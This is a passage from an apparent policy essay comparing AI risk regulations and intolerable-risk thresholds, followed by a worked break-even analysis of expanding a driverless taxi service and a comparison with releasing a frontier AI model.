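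| US medical-device rules | Regulators weigh them for the riskiest new devices | Mostly missed | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Developers' own safety policies | Usually none in the thresholds | Mostly missed | Company leaders, with some board oversight | A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards |

The EU published its code in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk but requires them to define those criteria in advance and add a safety margin. If a risk becomes unacceptable, developers must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. They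 must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, which is close to a stopping threshold. For their most capable models, they generally have to update that case at least every six months.

The code covers gradual harm unevenly. Developers must consider public mental health and democratic processes when they list risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so the code probably leaves out loss of skill, which less advanced models can cause just as well. The four risks that every developer must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

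The US guidance, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), applies when an agency uses AI as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deployment, the agency must assess the expected benefit and the effects of both using and not using the AI. An official can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk; few rules allow for their own side effects in this way. But if an agency follows every step and then discovers a harm, it only has to take "appropriate mitigations." Limited pilot programs are exempt from the required practices, except where following them is practicable. Comparison groups are easiest to set up in a pilot, so the exemption may waste the best chance to learn what effects the AI has.

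Much also depends on which uses count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't qualify. Such software could still influence thousands of hiring decisions without being the principal basis for any of them.

Medical devices have the oldest monitoring rules. Manufacturers must generally report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused within 30 days, and the FDA can order further studies after a device goes on sale. For the riskiest new devices, the FDA weighs probable benefit against probable injury. Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Small increases in risk can accumulate over a chain of such comparisons,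 as they can when AI is judged by marginal risk. Since 2022, makers have also been able to get specified future updates approved in advance, a small example of planned adaptation. But the reporting system depends on incidents, such as a missed cancer, so it does not pick up a radiologist's slow decline in reading scans without AI.

Developers' own policies matter most where governments hold back from regulating. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers with the EU code and listed safety policies for only five. The other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are all Chinese and had none.

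*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that under some companies' policies, crossing a threshold stops development or release, while under others it triggers stronger safeguards. The policies often leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires, and few explain how the company would judge several risks together. Outsiders know little about how companies decide to use a new model internally.

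OpenAI's April 2025 policy shows how a definition can exclude gradual harm. To qualify for the policy's strictest tracking, a risk had to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. These criteria make sense for a policy about catastrophes, but they leave other harms to teams without the same power to stop a release.

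### Risks that no benefit can justify

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes a category of risks that no benefit can justify. Regulators would weigh benefits only for risks below that threshold. For weapons, a model would cross the threshold if it were substantially more useful for planning an attack than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. This threshold is deliberately set below the point where disaster becomes likely. Some thresholds would ignore the model's safeguards because users can often get around them. The proposal would not let companies choose the thresholds. In a survey it cites, between 51 and 78 percent of experts wanted third parties to set them.

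Other industries already use a similar scheme. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an activity may normally impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further attention. Between these limits, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator allows risks above the upper limit for exceptional reasons.

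A fixed limit does not depend on an estimate of benefits, which the developer usually supplies and can inflate under commercial pressure. It can also be applied when the possible loss is so large that break-even analysis gives no answer.

The objection to an absolute line is that refusing a system can also carry an intolerable risk, for instance if a model that could help design a pathogen could also help stop a natural pandemic. I think an absolute line is still reasonable for openly released weights, but less so for a model that vetted vaccine researchers use under supervision, where the company can end access the same day.

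Absolute limits are poorly suited to gradual harms such as declining skill, because the decline does not become intolerable in any particular year. The Berkeley researchers' proposal covers slow social harms such as misinformation and discrimination, but the researchers accept that the right response to misinformation may be to restrict certain uses instead of halting development.

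## A worked example: expanding a driverless taxi service

Suppose a city must decide whether to let a company run driverless taxis on its streets, excluding freeways, for 100 million miles a year. (In California the state makes this decision, but the weighing would be the same.) The city can approve the whole service for five years, allow a smaller first stage, or refuse. If it refuses, some people will travel with human drivers and others by bus or on foot, and that mixture is the baseline.

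A New York estimate gives the size of the fleet. Streetsblog NYC (2026) describes a report by Hunter College and Open Plans in which 2,000 driverless taxis would drive 293,800 miles a day, so 100 million miles a year would take about 1,900 cars. The other starting numbers are:

| Entry | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | Measured, then adjusted for location and unreported crashes |
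| Cut in injury crashes, high | 82% | Measured |
| Cut in injury crashes, low | 35% | Measured for all crashes in San Francisco, assumed for injuries |
| Empty miles per passenger mile, driverless taxis | 0.71 | Measured in California |
| Empty miles per passenger mile, Uber and Lyft | 0.49 | Measured in New York |
| What riders would have done otherwise | Several mixtures | Assumed |
| People injured in a fleet-wide disaster | 5,000 | Assumed |

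### Crashes avoided

Human drivers would have about 377 injury crashes over 100 million miles. An 82 percent cut would prevent about 310 of them, and a 35 percent cut about 132.

The 35 percent figure is deliberately conservative because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81 percent reduction.

A low total of avoided crashes can also come from streets that are already safe. In Phoenix, Waymo puts the human rate at only 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, and its cars had 71 percent fewer, so 100 million miles there would avoid about 139 injury crashes. With San Francisco's figures, the same mileage would avoid 604, so a city should start its estimate from its own crash records.

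### Miles that nobody would have driven

A taxi prevents crashes only if it takes the place of a human driver. Let h be the human crash rate, c the percentage cut, M the taxis' yearly miles, and s the share of those miles that nobody would otherwise have driven. Without the taxis there would be hM(1 − s) crashes. With them there are hM(1 − c). The number avoided is the difference:

hM(c − s)

The benefit is zero when s equals c, so the service adds crashes once more than 82 percent of its miles are new, or more than 35 percent in the harsh case.

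The 82 percent applies to the fleet's own miles, but Waymo mistakenly applies a similar figure to overall driving. It argues that its service could increase crashes only by raising overall driving by more than 80 percent, which it considers unrealistic. If the city's residents drive 3 billion miles a year, 82 million new miles would cancel the benefit while raising overall driving by less than 3 percent.

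Some of the new miles are driven without passengers. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up the mileage that Waymo reported to California regulators from August 2023 through December 2025. Only about 54 percent of the 86 million miles had a passenger on board. The share rose from 36 percent at the start but has stayed between 55 and 57 percent since mid-2025.

The Hunter College report gives a slightly better figure for Waymo of 1.71 miles driven per passenger mile, which Abdelhalim's totals broadly support, and compares it with 1.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. If the rider would otherwise have called an Uber, 0.22 of the 1.71 miles are new, or 13 percent. If the rider would have driven their own car straight there, 0.71 are new, or 42 percent. If the rider would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, all 1.71 are new.

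| What every rider would have done | New miles | Injury crashes avoided, 82% cut | Injury crashes avoided, 35% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called an Uber or Lyft | 13% | 261 | 83 |
| Driven their own car | 42% | 153 | −25 |
| Taken a bus, walked or stayed at home | 100% | −67 | −245 |

A minus sign means added crashes. Uber and Lyft may drive empty more often elsewhere than in New York. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that they drive more than 40 percent of their miles empty, which would make their share of empty miles only slightly lower than Waymo's.

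### Where the riders come from

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking driverless taxi riders how they would otherwise have traveled. The nearest evidence is about Uber and Lyft. *Correlates of Modal Substitution and Induced Travel of Ridehailing in California* (Giller, Young and Circella, 2024), which used surveys from 2018 and 2019, found that more than half of the trips replaced public transit, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new driving, and 5.8 percent would not have happened at all. If half of driverless taxi trips were of these kinds, and the rest replaced trips in riders' own cars, about 71 percent of the miles would be new. Even with an 82 percent lower rate of injury crashes per mile, the service would avoid only about 43 injury crashes a year.

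But many people who take a driverless taxi would otherwise have called Uber. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber riders who started using Waymo in late 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, about the same as for riders who never tried Waymo. Their total rideshare trips rose from 22.8 to 25.3 each. If they had followed the other riders' trend, they would have taken about 20, so about five rides each seem to be additional to the ride-hailing they would otherwise have done. However, these were unusually heavy riders, and they may have chosen to try Waymo because they were about to travel more. The receipts also don't show whether the extra rides replaced car trips, bus trips or no trip at all.

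Uber likewise tells its investors that driverless cars have expanded the whole ride-hailing market in San Francisco, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026). Uber has a reason to say so, since its investors worry that Waymo will take its customers.

For a middle case, assume that 40 percent of the taxis' miles serve people who would have called an Uber or Lyft, 30 percent serve people who would have driven themselves, and 30 percent serve people who would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. About 48 percent of the miles are then new. If the taxis have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, the city avoids about 130 injury crashes a year, less than half of the headline figure. If they have only 35 percent fewer, the city has about 48 more injury crashes a year than it would without the taxis.

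Studies of a future with many driverless cars find a smaller effect on total driving. Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, describes a pooled analysis by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly in which such cars raise total driving by about 6 percent on average. If every car in the city were driverless and driving rose by that much, an 82 percent cut in injury crashes per mile would still mean 81 percent fewer injury crashes overall. New miles weaken the case more for a small fleet that takes its riders from buses.

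Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs*, objects that most of the 25 pooled studies are simulations that build in extra travel by assuming driverless cars make travel cheaper or less tiring. He wants researchers to use operating data, and points out that Waymo's empty share fell from about 63 to 44 percent. His criticism of the 6 percent estimate is fair, but the operating data are less encouraging than he suggests because most of the improvement came early.

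### Congestion and the city's own totals

New miles also slow everyone else down. SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025), the San Francisco transportation authority's regular traffic report, found that rush-hour speeds on main streets fell by 4 percent between 2024 and 2025, and by 6 to 7 percent downtown. Midweek traffic counts rose by 5 percent from 2023 to 2025, though traffic was still at only 92 percent of its 2019 level. Waymo grew quickly over those years, but commuters were also returning, and the data can't separate the two causes.

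The added traffic depends partly on how often the taxis can park. In California, driverless taxis spend about 58 percent of their empty time parked. The Hunter College report estimates that if they could park only 25 percent of the time in New York, a fleet of 2,000 would drive another 62,000 miles a day. Empty miles would rise to about 1.06 for each passenger mile, and when a taxi ride replaced a private car trip, 51 percent of its miles would be new, up from 42 percent. Streetsblog NYC, which shares a parent company with Open Plans, calls the added traffic frustrating but not massive. Waymo replied that its empty share is falling and that its cars are a small fraction of ride-hailing vehicles wherever it operates.

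Critics also point to citywide injuries, which have not fallen. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports 2,896 traffic injuries in San Francisco in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. The article calls this a 2.6 percent increase, but it is 0.4 percent. Such a total typically changes by about 75 between two years by chance alone, which could hide most of any reduction a small fleet achieved, so the figures are only weak evidence against Waymo, though they don't support it either.

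### A disaster that involves the whole fleet

Suppose one shared failure would injure 5,000 people. By the break-even formula, it outweighs the benefit if its yearly chance is above 310 ÷ 5,000, or 6.2 percent. The threshold is 2.6 percent with a 35 percent cut and no new miles (132 ÷ 5,000), and also with an 82 percent cut and the middle case for new miles. These thresholds are too low because they count one injured person per avoided crash, while the average American injury crash hurts about 1.4.

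An ordinary software fault could hardly cause 5,000 injuries in a fleet of 1,900 cars, which would be more than two and a half injuries per car. At human crash rates, the fleet would have about one injury crash a day. To injure 5,000 people in a day, a bad update would have to make the cars about 5,000 times as dangerous as human drivers. To injure that many over a month, it would have to make them 160 times as dangerous without anyone stopping the service.

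Stalled cars are a more likely failure, but they do less harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the December 2025 blackout, and that some stalled more than once. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The fire department recorded three cases in which a car got in its way, though the city thinks many cases went unrecorded.

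A fleet of 1,900 might have caused seven such cases. If the fleet stopped like this once every five years, each stoppage would have to injure 1,550 people to offset an 82 percent cut, or 660 to offset a 35 percent cut. An earthquake with fires could come closer to those numbers, because stalled cars might block evacuation routes. The city asks regulators to plan for that scenario.

Deliberate attack is the most plausible way to reach 5,000. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep from miles away through its cellular connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that attackers get into the system that sends commands to the fleet, a 30 percent chance that they can override each car's own collision avoidance, and a 30 percent chance that they injure thousands before someone cuts them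 off. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 0.18 percent. Doubling all three guesses raises it to 1.4 percent, still below both thresholds.

These are placeholders, and the record is too short to replace them. Waymo has offered the public driverless rides since 2020, and six years without such an attack rule out only a yearly chance above about 40 percent. Ruling out a chance above 6.2 percent would take 48 years without an attack, and ruling out one above 2.6 percent would take about 114. Better evidence would come from hiring attackers to try to break in, and from having engineers check whether a remote command can make a car ignore a pedestrian. It would also help to know how many cars receive a software update at once.

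### Harms without a price

Some drivers will lose work, roughly 900 in the middle case if a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year. This harm shrinks as the problem of new miles grows, because a driverless ride that replaces an Uber takes income from a driver and helps prevent crashes, while one that replaces a bus trip does neither.

Data on drivers' pay are mixed. Gridwise Analytics (2026), a company that tracks drivers' earnings, reported in January that drivers in five cities with driverless taxis were completing fewer trips an hour and that hourly pay had fallen in three of those cities. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which covers data through the second quarter of 2026, found that San Francisco's drivers were earning 16 percent more per quarter than two years before. Uber and Lyft were keeping a smaller share of each fare in the city, perhaps to hold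 on to drivers. But quarterly earnings also rise when people work longer hours, and drivers who have quit don't appear in the average. Gridwise says its comparison can't isolate the effect of driverless taxis.

Loss of driving skill is barely a concern yet. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports a survey in which about 5 percent of Los Angeles County residents had taken a driverless ride in the past year, while 91 percent traveled by private car. The group to monitor is teenagers who never learn to drive, because they could not drive themselves if the service stopped.

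Dependence on one company is a bigger problem, and the city can limit it from the start by keeping its night buses and leaving room for a second operator. The city should also expect companies to lobby over how fast the service expands. Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026) describes Waymo lobbying for faster approval and Uber for a staggered rollout. A slower rollout suits Uber's business whether or not it is safer.

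### Choosing

Suppose the first stage allows 25 million miles in one year, and the city then expands to 100 million or stops. Over five years, with the middle case for new miles, the options compare like this:

| Choice | If the cut is 82% | If the cut is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval that the city can't withdraw | 650 injury crashes avoided | 240 added |
| First stage, then expand or stop | About 550 avoided | 12 added |
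| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The first stage is better than full approval if the chance of the 35 percent case is above about 30 percent. That chance is probably lower in a city like those already measured, since Waymo and IIHS agree so closely on injury crashes. If the city could withdraw a full approval after a year as easily as a small one, the chance would have to be above 73 percent for the first stage to be better. On crash numbers alone, the case for a cap is weak.

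A short first stage is still the best choice, for other reasons. Nobody knows what kinds of transport the riders will switch from, and a service that takes most of them from buses could do harm even with excellent software. The emergency plan needs testing at each fleet size, because the remote staff who could handle a small fleet in San Francisco could not handle a larger one. The company also has the most reason to share its data while it wants something from regulators. San Francisco's transportation agency says that companies cooperate best with local agencies when a permit decision is pending.

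Six months would be enough. At 6.25 million miles a quarter, an 82 percent cut in injury crashes would leave about four a quarter, and a 35 percent cut would leave about fifteen. If the city halts expansion at nine or more, it will wrongly halt a service that achieves the 82 percent cut in about 3 percent of quarters, and it will fail to halt one that achieves only the 35 percent cut about as often. Waiting six months instead of twelve also halves the avoidable crashes during the delay.

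| Indicator | Expand if | Halt or shrink if |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per quarter in the first stage | 8 or fewer | 9 or more |
| Share of miles that are new, from rider surveys and mileage records | Below 50% | Above 70% |
| Unannounced rehearsal of a large power cut | Staff answer emergency calls within a minute | Dispatchers wait on hold as they did in December 2025 |
| Attempted break-in by hired attackers | They can't command any car | They can command several cars at once |

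Apart from the crash threshold, these limits are judgments that the city would have to defend. If between 50 and 70 percent of the miles were new, the city could hold the fleet at its present size and try to reduce empty driving, for example by charging for empty miles. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* estimates that paying to park in California for the hours Waymo's cars spent cruising empty would have cost $17 million to $27 million. A charge would work better alongside designated curb spaces, since a car with nowhere to park has to keep moving. Waymo wants such spaces too, so this may be a risk-superior option, with less traffic and more crashes avoided per mile, though other people would lose the parking.

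### The same sheet for a frontier model

Now suppose an AI company has finished a general-purpose model more capable than any on the market and is deciding whether to release it. The rows of the sheet stay the same.

| Entry | Driverless taxis | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Miles | The company can count users and tasks, but one task may be a recipe and another a cyberattack |
| Baseline | Human drivers, buses, walking | Partly known: rival models, and open ones a few months behind |
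| Harm removed | 310 injury crashes a year, before new miles | Trials of single uses, with no total |
| New use that offsets the benefit | Surveys can measure it | Unknown, since cheap text and code also mean more fraud |
| Gradual harm | Small so far | Measured in a few trials, mostly of older models |
| Worst event | Limited by the number of cars | No agreed limit |
| Chance of the worst event | Tests can narrow it | Expert averages for all AI together |
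| Undoing the decision | Park the cars | Possible if the company hosts the model, impossible once it publishes the weights |

The company can still fill the gaps with guesses and get a total. Suppose the model would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and the catastrophe to avoid would kill a million people. The release would cause as many expected deaths as it prevents if it added 1 percentage point a year to the chance of that catastrophe. The highest average in the Delphi survey was about 4.7 percent a year, but that covered all AI systems together and included some catastrophes that kill far fewer people. If this release accounts for more than about a fifth of that figure, the company should hold the model back.

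If the model would prevent 100,000 deaths instead, the threshold is 10 points a year, and the release passes even if it accounts for the whole risk. Nobody knows which of the two guesses about the benefit is closer, or how much of the risk one model accounts for. The taxi calculation also has gaps, but most plausible values give the same answer, and a six-month trial can fill the largest gap. The same kind of trial for a frontier model would reveal a good deal about its everyday uses but little about the chance of a catastrophe.

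The company can set conditions, because a condition usually depends on only one row. Outside testers can compare how far untrained people get toward making a weapon with the model and with the tools they already have, and the company can hold the release if the model helps substantially. It can host the model itself so that it can end access, and it can put off deciding whether to publish the weights. It can start with enough users to detect a harm of a stated size, and write down beforehand which result will make it withdraw the model. None of these steps depends on how many deaths the model will prevent in all its uses.

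The institutions that adopt the model can measure its benefits more easily, one use at a time. A hospital that wants to use it to read mammograms can estimate most of the rows itself. It can't estimate the chance that a fault will hit every hospital at once, but the developer can help by telling it how many others rely on the same model and when the next update is due.
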